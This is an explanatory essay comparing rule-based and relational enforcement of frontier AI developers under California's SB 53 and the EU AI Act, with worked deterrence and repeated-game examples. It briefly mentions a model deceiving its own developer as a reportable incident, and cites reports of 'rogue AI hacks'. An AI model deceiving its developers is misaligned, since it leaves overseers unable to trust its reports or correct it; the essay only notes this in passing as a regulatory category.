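# Rule-based and relational enforcement in regulating AI developers

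## What rule-based and relational enforcement are

Rule-based enforcement and relational enforcement are two ways a public regulator can get a company to comply with the law. In rule-based enforcement, lawmakers fix duties and penalties in advance, and a company that breaks a duty pays the stated penalty once somebody proves the breach. In relational enforcement, a company complies because both it and the regulator would lose something if their continuing relationship broke down. Environmental agencies, bank supervisors and competition authorities have long mixed the two. Regulators now face this choice with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among them), because California's law on them took effect in January 2026 and the European Union began enforcing its own in August.

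### One fault, handled two ways

Suppose a developer released a model two months ago, and its engineers now discover that an odd but easy way of phrasing requests gets the model to write working attacks on hospital networks. As far as the company can tell, nobody has used the trick. Fixing the problem will take three weeks, during which the model will be worse at ordinary programming.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets a fixed duty and a maximum fine for breaching it. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. A large developer that fails to report risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. When a company finds a fault, its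 lawyers therefore ask whether the fault meets the definition. If it does, the company either reports it or takes the chance that nobody will find out. Otherwise, the company owes the state no report and can make the repair whenever it likes. The definition mostly covers harm that has already happened, along with cases where a model deceives its own developer, so a fault that has hurt nobody could well fall outside it.

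Under relational enforcement, the same company has a standing relationship with an official who expects to hear about anything serious. Its head of safety has spoken to her every other week for a year. No statute lists this kind of fault or sets a deadline for reporting it, but he phones her the same afternoon, because when he told her early about a smaller problem last spring, she let the engineers finish the repair before she asked for any documents. She asks for the logs and a repair date, and agrees to keep the fault quiet until the repair is out. If the company had hidden the fault and she had read about it later in a newspaper, she might have had no fine to impose. But she would have stopped taking the company's word for things and gone through its next release line by line. Years of that treatment would be worse for the company than three awkward weeks.

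A fixed duty applies only to what its definition covers. An official who relies on her relationship with a company can ask about anything she wants to know, but she has little influence over a company that does not care what she thinks of it.

### The two definitions

Rule-based enforcement requires a duty and a penalty that exist before the company acts, and a finding by a court or an official that the company broke the duty. The penalty can be a range with a ceiling, as in California, but it must depend on the proven breach and not on anything the regulator hopes to get from the company later. A company can then estimate its expected penalty by multiplying the penalty by the probability that someone detects and punishes the breach. For example, a $1 million fine with a one-in-ten chance of punishment gives an expected penalty of $100,000.

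Relational enforcement borrows its logic from the economics of contracts. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, define relational contracts as "informal agreements sustained by the value of future relationships". No court stands behind such an agreement. Each side keeps it out of its own interest, which is what economists mean by calling it self-enforcing. (Legal scholars often use "relational contract" more widely, for long-term contracts that courts do enforce.)

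The value of continuing the relationship also limits what the parties can credibly promise. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) summarises a model by the economist Jonathan Levin in which one party may pay the other a discretionary bonus. The gap between the largest and smallest bonus cannot exceed the value of the two parties' future gains from staying together, with later gains counting for less. If the gap were larger, the payer would do better to break its word.

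A regulator can give or withhold good treatment, such as answering quickly, accepting a company's account without demanding proof, or practising forbearance (choosing not to use a power it has). In return, it gets information that it could not easily have extracted by force. In trade, a buyer who falls out with a supplier can go elsewhere, but a regulator and a company in its territory have to keep dealing with each other on worse terms. Those terms consist largely of the regulator's formal legal powers, so a regulator with no powers in reserve probably has weak relationships with companies.

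### How precise the duty is

The word "rule" causes confusion because much of the literature uses it to describe how specific a duty is. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts "rule-based regulation" with "principle-based regulation" in this sense. "Evaluate every frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release" is a rule, and "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is a principle. The paper places duties on a scale between the two and deliberately leaves out how regulators enforce them. A regulator can punish breaches of a vague duty with heavy fines or handle a very precise duty through patient conversation.

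*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content in advance, as with a speed limit of 70 miles per hour. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, gets its content when a judge applies it to something a driver has already done. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, contained a standard that would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). A developer could not have known for certain what reasonable care required until a judge ruled on it, quite possibly after a disaster. A principle, as Schuett and colleagues use the term, differs slightly from a standard because the company decides what the principle requires and the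 regulator then checks that interpretation.

Kaplow treats the choice largely as a matter of cost. Rules usually cost more to write, while standards usually cost more to use, both for people who have to guess how a standard applies to them and for the judge who applies it later. For illustration, if a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time someone applies it, and a standard costs 10 to write and 4 to apply, each has cost 130 after 30 applications, and the rule is cheaper from then on. Drivers and police apply a speed limit millions of times, so a rule is cheaper there. A rule about frontier models applies to a handful of companies with a few major releases a year each, and lawmakers may need to rewrite it before it has been applied 30 times. On cost alone, then, standards look like the better choice for frontier AI.

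Kaplow also gives a reason for caution about standards. People are more likely to follow a rule when they can cheaply find out what it means for them. This matters less for companies with large legal departments. A more serious objection is that the cost comparison assumes everyone knows what compliance costs. A developer knows this far better than a regulator does, and under a standard it can falsely claim that a safeguard was unreasonably expensive.

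How detailed a law is doesn't depend on whether it is a rule or a standard, as Kaplow argues in that article and in a later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). A rule can be crude, like a ban on training any model above a certain size, or it can have fifty pages of exceptions. A judge applying a standard can likewise consider one fact or many.

A known weakness of precise duties is that companies look for ways around them. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026), a simulation study, models companies that choose among seven strategies, from exceeding the required quality to open noncompliance. It finds that rules a computer can check may speed up companies' search for profitable positions near the legal boundary. This result is suggestive at best, because the model assumes that companies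 copy one another's profitable strategies more readily as rules become easier to compute. Gaps in what rules cover are better documented. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI.

Crossing the precision of the duty with the manner of enforcement gives four combinations.

| | Penalty for a proven breach | Continuing relationship |
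|---|---|---|
| **Precise duty** | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million (SB 53) | Publish a summary of training data, with informal talks before formal demands (EU AI Act) |
| **Broad duty** | Address risks of large-scale harm, or face a fine (EU AI Act) | Keep risk at an acceptable level, as judged by officials with wide discretion (proposal by Schuett and colleagues) |

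The AI Act appears in two cells because one law can contain several duties, and one enforcer can treat them differently. The entry on training data refers to August 2026, when the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act against providers of general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal compliance talks. The Office seems to have been more patient with companies that joined the talks. Even this duty is somewhat imprecise, since the summary must be "sufficiently detailed".

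### When principles suit frontier AI, and when rules do

Schuett and colleagues recommend that lawmakers begin with broad principles, have regulators and outside experts closely watch how developers apply them, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. They base this on seven assumptions. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and that many safety practices are so new that nobody can be sure which ones work. They also assume that developers are best placed to invent better practices, have incentives that diverge from the public interest, and are rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty. Finally, they assume that regulators lack expertise and information but can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.

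Most of the argument depends on that last assumption, which is open to doubt. An official who reads a company's argument that its model is safe has to notice what the argument leaves out, and that may take nearly as much knowledge as writing the rule would have. Schuett and colleagues answer that regulators can call on independent experts in the meantime. They also concede that the divergence of incentives is a reason not to trust companies to interpret a principle for themselves, but equally a reason to expect them to tick boxes and exploit loopholes under a rule.

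They would move towards specific rules under three conditions: if adequate safety measures existed and policymakers could put them into words, if people outside the companies, such as academics, could improve those measures about as well as the companies can, and if legal certainty became a central aim of policy. They judged in 2024 that these conditions did not generally hold. Some duties were already ready to become rules, such as reporting specified kinds of information about models. They expected more duties to follow as good practice settled.

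American nuclear regulation went in the opposite direction, starting with specific requirements and moving towards principles from the 1990s, after the requirements had proved burdensome without ruling out major accidents. The nuclear regulator began with more expertise than the industry because the military had developed the technology first, as Schuett and colleagues point out, but no AI regulator has had that advantage.

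Their scale doesn't cover enforcement, but their proposals lean towards the relational kind. They call collaboration between regulators and developers vital and suggest that some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. Broad duties tend to encourage relational enforcement. A breach of a vague duty is hard to prove, so the threat of a fine stays weak until officials and the company have talked through what the duty requires.

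### What relational enforcement is not

Self-regulation has no public enforcer. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies committed to adopt policies that tie safety measures to what their models can do. A company that dropped its policy might lose customers or staff, but it would not have broken an agreement with an official who could respond by treating it worse.

Under lenient enforcement, an official lets breaches pass and expects nothing in return. Relational forbearance depends on how the company behaves. The official in the hospital-network case gave the company time because it had been candid with her, and she would not have continued to do so otherwise.

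From outside, relational enforcement is hard to distinguish from regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public. Both produce friendly meetings and few fines. The difference shows when a company has misled the regulator, because a captured official finds excuses for the company while an independent one becomes harder to deal with. If no company is ever caught, observers can't see this difference, so a record of few penalties is evidence for neither. This problem particularly affects supervision, which *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* describes as governments giving officials both information-gathering powers and significant discretion.

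### The companies and their enforcers

Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers and that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. An official can know all of these companies personally, which would be impossible with restaurants or farms. The companies are also wealthy enough to absorb a fixed fine easily.

AI development also moves quickly enough to make a written threshold outdated. SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

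Above all, developers know more than their regulators. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry, including the data companies train on and the tests they run before release. This makes it harder for regulators both to prove a breach and to know whether a cooperative company is telling the truth.

In the EU, the AI Office can request technical documents from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). National authorities enforce the AI Act for most other AI systems. Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and the attorney general can sue for penalties. New York and Illinois have since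 enacted frontier AI laws that also centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

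## How fixed rules and penalties deter

The AI Act and SB 53 both threaten companies with fines, but a fine deters only if a company thinks it would lose more by breaking the rule than it would gain. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account in a 1968 article, *Crime and Punishment*, which appeared again in a 1974 collection. He treats lawbreaking as an ordinary choice: a person commits an offence if it promises more than the same time and money would bring in some other use. For a company that cares only about its average profit, the choice comes down to one comparison. The company complies when

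*p* × *f* > *g*

Here *g* is the gain from the breach, meaning everything the company earns or saves by breaking the rule. The penalty, *f*, is the amount it ends up paying, which can be far below the legal maximum. The probability of punishment, *p*, is the combined chance that someone notices the breach, the regulator proves it, and the fine survives any appeal. These chances multiply, so if they are 50%, 60% and 70%, *p* is only 21%. Companies act on their own estimates of these values, so a regulator that catches more breaches than they expect doesn't deter them any further until they find out.

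### A worked example

A hypothetical developer with a yearly turnover of €30 billion can gain €200 million by skipping a legally required evaluation, mostly by releasing its model a few weeks before a rival. For an intentional or negligent breach, the AI Act allows a fine on model providers of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's page on *Article 101*. The maximum fine is therefore €900 million, and the developer complies only if it puts the probability of punishment above about 22% (200/900). At the 21% calculated above, it would skip the evaluation. If it expected a fine of only half the maximum, the probability would have to exceed 44%.

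SB 53's fine would do little to deter the same developer. Even if punishment for a single violation were certain, the developer would pay at most $1 million and keep nearly all of its gain. California would have to prove some 200 separate violations for the fines to match that gain. The legislature cut the maximum from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, but even $10 million wouldn't have been enough. SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that took $1 billion of computing, the first fine could have reached $100 million, about half of the gain in the example.

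Fines based on turnover are also weak when a company has low sales. A start-up with €50 million in sales faces a maximum fine of €15 million under the AI Act, but being first with an impressive model might bring it several hundred million from investors. Even if punishment were certain, the fine would be too small to deter it.

A company can also lose customers when a breach becomes public, which adds to the deterrent effect of a fine. If exposure cost the invented developer €600 million in lost business, the probability of being caught needed to deter it under the AI Act would fall from 22% to about 13%. Under SB 53 it would be about 33%, and nearly all of the deterrence would come from the threat of losing customers.

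### Likelier punishment or larger fines

In the formula, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the probability of punishment. But catching offenders costs the public much more, because it takes staff and courts, while a fine only moves money from one party to another. Becker concludes that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously. English-speaking countries did something similar in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when they punished severely but convicted rarely.

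People who dislike risk respond more to a larger penalty, and people who enjoy it respond more to a higher chance of being caught. Becker notes that people with judicial experience generally think the chance of conviction matters more, and that early statistical studies of seven serious crimes in the United States usually found the same. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a working paper for the Institute for Law & AI, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) suggest that, for AI, spending on monitoring may deter more than raising statutory penalties, and that well-publicised cases may matter mainly because they make punishment look more likely.

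The studies that Becker cites are about crimes such as robbery and car theft, and a board with lawyers may weigh a large, unlikely fine more carefully than a car thief weighs a prison sentence. But the lawyer John Coffee cites role-playing experiments in which businesspeople took bigger risks in small groups than alone. Coffee suspects that groups become more optimistic about what they can get away with. Decisions to release a model are presumably group decisions too, so there is some reason to think the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity for AI companies as well.

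### The case for fixed rules

Supporters of fixed rules say that breaches are easy to see, which is true of some duties on AI developers. Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework, and a regulator knows whether a company has submitted a model for review before release. Curl and Rozenshtein contrast such duties with a requirement that a company's internal practices match its public commitments, which outsiders can hardly check. A skipped evaluation is similarly hard to detect. So are violations involving models that a company uses only in-house, where, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), enforcement is difficult because nobody outside knows a violation has occurred. The breaches that are easy to see are mostly failures to produce a document, and a company can produce a document without making its model safer.

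Penalties fixed in statute also treat companies equally, so one with friends in government pays the same as one without. But a $1 million ceiling matters more to a company with $600 million in revenue than to Google. SB 53's penalty applies, among other things, to a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). If two companies skip the same evaluation, only the one that had promised to run it is in breach, so developers have a reason to promise less.

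The AI Office openly treats companies differently depending on whether they have signed the Code of Practice, the voluntary way to show compliance. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Office's guidelines offer signatories more trust, while other companies are told to expect more requests for information. This may be a sensible use of a small staff, but it gives up some of the equal treatment that fixed rules are meant to provide.

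Fixed penalties should also prevent officials from trading leniency for a future job or to avoid conflict, because an official without discretion has no leniency to offer. In practice, officials tend to regain discretion. Both laws set maximum fines, so someone still has to choose the amount. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes how duties that look absolute soften once a regulator issues guidance, because its enforcement policy often implies that a company that followed the guidance need only fix the problem. Regulators also find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated failures, because no system of governance can prevent every failure. The result is a duty of due diligence, which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of absolute. Bargaining can also move to an earlier stage, as it did when California's legislature cut the maximum fine before the bill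 passed.

The best argument for fixed rules, at least for AI, is that companies and their investors can plan around them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of empirical research, reports that companies often change their behaviour in anticipation of a law. A known duty also helps staff, because an engineer who wants three more weeks for testing can point to the statute instead of arguing from her own judgment.

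Predictability also lets a company work out what a breach would cost and then decide to pay. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) quotes the regulation scholar Julia Black: "when compliance becomes a matter of risk management, non-compliance becomes an option." *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) summarises a 2000 study by the economists Gneezy and Rustichini, which found that parents collected their children late from day care more often after the centres introduced a fine. The parents saw the fine as the price of being late. Day care is very different from frontier AI, but SB 53's $1 million penalty is low enough that a large developer could treat it the same way.

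### Old thresholds, gaps and literal compliance

AI rules can go out of date in two ways at once. The EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and California's definition of a frontier model starts at 10^26. Such thresholds can miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below the California figure, and *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) notes that newer reasoning models have loosened the link between training compute and ability. The thresholds can also come to cover companies that lawmakers never meant to regulate, because computing gets cheaper every year. Lawmakers can revise the numbers regularly. SB 53 has the California Department of Technology recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027, according to a second analysis by the California Legislature,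 but the legislature still has to act on them.

Gaps are harder to close because lawmakers often don't know where they are. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that existing standards under the AI Act don't yet adequately reflect the characteristics of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The Act also gives little guidance on classifying the risk of a system that can serve many purposes. Other gaps result from lobbying or compromise. California's legislature, for example, narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The usual remedy is to add a broad duty to the precise ones, as the AI Act does. A broad duty covers more conduct but lacks the predictability that made fixed rules attractive.

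Companies can also keep to the letter of a rule and miss its purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) uses the word "avoision" for conduct in the grey area between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. It argues that high compliance costs give companies a reason to escape as much of the AI Act as they can, while heavy fines give them a reason to stay within its wording. If that is right, raising the fine reduces open breaches but increases clever avoidance. The review of industry practice calls the result "symbolic compliance", where a company sets up committees and paperwork that satisfy the regulator without changing what it does.

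*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) shows mathematically that companies can also game some numerical tests by randomising between models. Suppose a rule demands at least 80% accuracy for each of two groups of users. One model scores 95% for the first group and 70% for the second, and another does the reverse, so both fail. But if the company sends each request to one of the two at random, accuracy averages 82.5% for each group, and the company passes. A regulator can choose a different measure or count every blend of failing models as a failure, but the second option would also reject some models that deserve to pass.

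A regulator also needs facts that only the developer has. To set a deterrent fine for the skipped evaluation, it would have to know that skipping was worth €200 million, and the company has no reason to tell it. It may also have to show that the breach was intentional or negligent. As Coffee observes, safety violations involve judgment, so those involved can persuade themselves that they did nothing wrong, and a prosecutor then struggles to prove otherwise. The regulator can require developers to hand over documents, and the Commission's page puts refusal under the same 3% ceiling as the other breaches. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for refusal. If he were right, a company with something serious to hide might do better to refuse. But a demand for documents only helps if the regulator knows what to ask for, and a skipped evaluation produces no report to request.

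### The deterrence trap

Under Becker's formula, breaches that are harder to detect need larger fines. Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, explains why this often fails with companies. Suppose a company worth $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime. If the chance of punishment is 25%, a fine of $4 million cancels the gain. If the chance is 8%, the fine has to be $12.5 million, which the company doesn't have. Courts can send a person to prison when a fine would be too large to pay, but they can't imprison a company. Coffee calls this the deterrence trap. He thinks it applies to many safety violations because they are easy to hide. A price-fixing ring involves several firms and many employees who might talk, while a safety violation can stay within a single firm.

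With a 1% chance of punishment, the hypothetical AI developer would fall into the deterrence trap, because a fine would have to exceed €20 billion, two-thirds of its yearly turnover, to deter it. The AI Act caps the company's fine at €900 million, far less than it could pay. Lawmakers could raise that ceiling, but another obstacle would remain.

Prosecutors and judges are reluctant to seek or impose very large fines. In the American price-fixing case over electrical equipment in the 1950s, the average company paid $16,550. General Electric paid the most, $437,500, which Coffee puts at about 0.1% of its profit. Between 1967 and 1970 the maximum fine for such offences was $50,000 per count, and the Justice Department asked for it in fewer than a third of the cases it won. Coffee argues that this reluctance arises because a fine on a company falls on other people. Shareholders lose first, then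 creditors, and if the fine is severe, workers lose jobs and customers pay higher prices. A company facing ruin can tell politicians and unions which plants it will have to close. A frontier developer could make a similar appeal on behalf of every business that has built products on its model.

These cases are old, and legislators have since authorized much larger fines. The EU's data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, and its law on online platforms allows up to 6%. But a higher maximum doesn't by itself lead courts or commissions to impose larger fines.

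Coffee's own solution is the equity fine. Instead of paying cash, the company issues new shares worth the amount of the fine to a fund for victims of crime, which can sell them. This dilutes the existing owners' shares but leaves the cash that pays workers in the company. An equity fine can be much larger than a cash fine because a company's market value is usually far greater than its cash. Managers would also dislike it, because a large block of shares for sale makes a hostile takeover easier. Coffee (2021) still argued for the idea forty years later, and remarked that cash fines now seem mainly to raise share prices. An equity fine might suit an AI developer with a huge valuation and little spare cash, although the fund would have trouble selling shares in a company that isn't listed on a stock exchange. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 provides for equity fines.

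Even a fine large enough to deter a company may not deter the person making the decision. In Coffee's example, a manager faces a 40% risk that the company's crime will come to light and a 50% risk of dismissal if he misses his profit target, so the crime is in his interest even though it is against the company's. A team leader at an AI developer who has to meet a launch date would be in a similar position. Coffee therefore wants to punish individuals as well as the company, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* lists personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent what their internal systems can do. Diamantis, writing for NYU Compliance & Enforcement, would replace all corporate fines with reforms that the state imposes on the company.

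### Market withdrawal

A regulator's threat to take a product off the market can deter a company regardless of how much cash it has. The AI Office can, in the most extreme case, require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Suppose the invented developer makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, or €6 billion a year. A three-month withdrawal would cost it €1.5 billion in sales. Adding the top fine brings the total to €2.4 billion, which lowers the probability needed to deter from 22% to about 8%. The true probability is somewhat higher, because the company would save some running costs. A start-up that could ignore a €15 million fine would also have to take withdrawal seriously.

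Withdrawing a model from the market works even against a developer that can't pay a fine, but officials would be even more reluctant to do it. European hospitals and software firms would lose the model too, and most of them would complain to the Commission rather than to the developer. The threat is most believable against a new model that few customers rely on yet, so there is reason to find breaches early, though the threat itself doesn't help anyone find them.

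### Whistleblowers

Employees can raise the probability of punishment by reporting violations. Suppose that inspectors alone would catch the skipped evaluation one time in ten. An independent 14% chance that an insider reports it raises the combined probability to just under 23%, which is enough to deter the hypothetical developer if every catch leads to the top fine. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* concludes that insiders may be the only reliable source of information about violations inside a company.

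SB 53 forbids developers from preventing covered employees from disclosing what they have reasonable cause to believe is a danger to the public or a violation of the law, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Whistleblowers also have a right to monthly updates on the investigation. The protection centres on employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety risks, who are most likely to know that an evaluation never took place. The legislature removed contractors from this protection, so when a company hires an outside firm to test its models, some of the best witnesses are unprotected.

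Precise rules have a clear advantage over broad standards for whistleblowing. An engineer can tell whether her company ran a required test, but she will find it much harder to judge whether it took reasonable care, and she risks her career if she reports it.

### Automated compliance

Withdrawal increases the penalty, and whistleblowers increase the chance that it is imposed. Cheaper compliance would reduce the gain from the breach. O'Keefe and Frazier expect future AI systems to do much of the compliance work, including running safety tests, monitoring for incidents, and writing and filing reports. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) predicts that algorithms will eventually handle all legal compliance, with software steering an AI system towards the rules throughout its life. If an automated evaluation took days instead of weeks and cut the developer's gain from skipping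 it to €50 million, the AI Act's top fine would deter the developer with about a 6% chance of being imposed.

O'Keefe and Frazier propose "automatability triggers", under which some laws would take effect only once compliance can be automated. Their example is a law against the unauthorised export of models that could help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. It would come into force only after the Secretary of Commerce found that an existing tool could identify such models with error rates of at most 1%, for no more than $10,000 a model. This would spare companies the cost of premature rules. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that models could gain the dangerous ability before the tool exists, and they warn that somebody building a dangerous model could use the tool's verdicts when training it.

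The proposal would help small developers more than large ones. *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites estimates of up to €400,000 for bringing some systems into line with the AI Act. That is a lot for a start-up, but only 0.2% of the €200 million in the example, where nearly all of the gain comes from releasing earlier. Automation can shorten the tests but, as O'Keefe and Frazier point out, not a waiting period fixed by law. Even with automated tests, a company whose evaluation finds a dangerous capability still has to spend weeks repairing the model or give up the release, and a company that expects such a result has the strongest reason to skip the test.

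Even with automation, the developer still knows more than the regulator. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that companies using an approved tool properly might face fewer inspections, or that a court might presume they had complied. Companies that gave the tool incomplete or misleading information would lose these benefits, but to enforce that exception, a regulator would have to know what the company had left out.

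## How a continuing relationship can secure compliance

A regulator can fine a developer only for violations it discovers and proves, so fines alone give the developer no reason to disclose the rest. Relational enforcement tries to give developers a reason to disclose. The idea began with a law professor who asked businesspeople in Wisconsin how they dealt with one another, and economists can now say fairly exactly when it works.

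### From handshakes to a theory

For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), Stewart Macaulay interviewed 68 businesspeople and lawyers, mostly connected with manufacturing. The businesspeople planned their deals less carefully than lawyers would have advised, and they hardly ever sued. One packaging manufacturer audited its files and found that 60% to 75% of its orders, depending on the year, had no legally binding contract. When an order went wrong, the firms dealt with it by telephone. Each wanted to keep doing business with the other, and a buyer who insisted on the contract's terms could expect the seller to do only what the contract required.

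Ian Macneil, another legal scholar, built a general account on such observations in 1978. His example of a pure one-off deal is a driver buying petrol on a motorway he rarely uses, where the two sides settle everything on the spot. In dealings that last for years, such as employment, nobody can foresee at the start what each side will need. The parties then judge a request by the whole history of their relationship, of which the original document is only one part. A frontier developer and its regulator are much closer to this second case.

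Baker, Gibbons and Murphy argued that the value of future business can hold informal agreements together even if neither side is especially honest. Jonathan Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) shows that in many cases the best agreement can stay the same from one period to the next, and that two levels of reward are enough when effort is hidden. A regulator could therefore treat a company as either in good standing or not, without a fine scale of favours.

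Levin also found that if only one side can judge performance, the relationship has to end when that side judges it bad enough, even though nobody may have cheated. An official's sense of whether a company is being honest with her is a judgment of this kind, so even a well-run relationship will sometimes end by mistake.

### Scholz's game

In 1984 the political scientist John Scholz applied repeated game theory to regulatory enforcement in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*. A company can go along with the purpose of a law or evade it where possible. The agency can be flexible and overlook technical breaches, or it can enforce every rule by the book. The payoffs below are invented, but they follow the ranking that Scholz's argument depends on.

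| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| **Company complies** | Company 3, agency 3 | Company 0, agency 5 |
| **Company evades** | Company 5, agency 0 | Company 1, agency 1 |

If the two meet only once, the company does better by evading whatever the agency does, and the agency does better by being strict whatever the company does. They end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

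The result changes when the agency and the company deal with each other repeatedly. Scholz recommended that agencies play tit for tat, a strategy that had won computer tournaments run by Robert Axelrod. The agency starts out flexible, becomes strict the next time if the company evades, and becomes flexible again once the company complies. A company that always evades then gets 5 the first time and 1 each time after that. One that alternates between evading and complying gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Steady compliance pays 3 each time, which is worth at least as much as either alternative if the company values a payoff next time at two-thirds or more of the same payoff today (a discount factor of at least two-thirds).

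### How large the future has to be

A numerical example shows how demanding this is. The hypothetical developer from the discussion of fines could gain *G* = €200 million by skipping an evaluation. Suppose that good standing with the regulator, which brings quicker answers and fewer demands for documents, is worth *v* to the developer every quarter, and that the developer's quarterly discount factor is *d*. Suppose also that the regulator notices every breach and never forgives one.

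A developer that skips the evaluation keeps *G* and loses *v* in every later quarter. In today's money the loss is

*v·d* + *v·d*² + *v·d*³ + … = *v·d*/(1−*d*)

so the developer complies if

*G* ≤ *v·d*/(1−*d*)

With *v* at €20 million and *d* at 0.95, the relationship is worth 19 times €20 million, or €380 million. That is more than €200 million, so the developer runs the evaluation.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance each quarter that the relationship will end anyway, because a new government reorganises the agency or the official takes another job. The developer multiplies its discount factor of 0.95 by 0.9 to get 0.855, which makes the relationship worth only about €118 million, so it skips the evaluation. More patience wouldn't change this, because even a developer that cared about next year's money as much as today's would value the relationship at only €180 million. For a developer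 with *d* at 0.95 to comply, the risk of an ending has to stay below about 4.3% a quarter, which means the developer must expect the relationship to last nearly six years.

Poor detection weakens the incentive to comply in a similar way. If the relationship is certain to continue but the regulator notices only half of all breaches, the developer expects to lose half of €380 million, or €190 million. That is slightly too little to deter it, so it again skips the evaluation. The regulator would have to notice about 53% of breaches to make the developer comply.

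Forgiveness also weakens deterrence. Tit for tat suits small, frequent temptations, but suspending the developer's good standing for a year would cost it only about €70 million. The regulator would have to withhold good standing for 15 quarters to outweigh a €200 million gain from noncompliance.

The least certain number is *v*. Good standing might be worth far less than €20 million a quarter to a real developer, especially if the regulator's unfriendly treatment means only a few more letters. But a company with €30 billion in yearly turnover takes in €20 million about every six hours. If the regulator's goodwill brought new models to market even a little sooner, good standing would easily be worth that much.

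### The regulator's own promises

The company also has to believe the regulator. In the hospital-network case, the head of safety phoned because he expected the official to keep the fault quiet and let the engineers finish. Once he has told her, she could gain in the short run by breaking that promise. She could open a case that he has largely proved for her, or announce the fault and get credit for catching it. She holds back because the company, and probably every other developer that heard of it, would stop phoning.

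An official's restraint depends on how long she expects to stay in the job. At a quarterly discount factor of 0.95, an official who expects to stay indefinitely values the company's future candour at 19 times what it brings her in a quarter, while one who leaves in six months and cares only about her own tenure values it at less than twice that quarterly benefit. An agency can lengthen this time horizon by publishing how it treats companies that come forward and by holding successors to the same policy.

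Officials cannot always guarantee a developer confidentiality, because legislators can demand documents and journalists may get them under freedom-of-information laws. An emergency official in California also cannot guarantee leniency over a reported incident, because the attorney general controls enforcement. The European AI Office both receives incident reports and enforces the rules, so it is better placed to keep a promise of leniency.

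The official also cannot promise to forgive every breach that a company admits, because the developer could then skip its evaluation, release its model early, confess and keep the €200 million.

### Formal powers behind the relationship

A fine and a continuing relationship can together deter a breach that neither would deter alone. At the 21% chance of punishment from the earlier example, a fine alone would have to reach about €950 million to deter the developer, which is above the AI Act's ceiling for this company. The relationship alone, with half of all breaches noticed, deters breaches that would gain the developer up to €190 million, which is €10 million short of the gain in this case. With the relationship in place, a fine of about €48 million is enough, because the expected fine has to cover only the remaining €10 million.

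Relational enforcement works because an official can withdraw a developer's good standing as soon as she notices a breach, without having to prove it to a court. This makes it attractive in practice but also easy to abuse.

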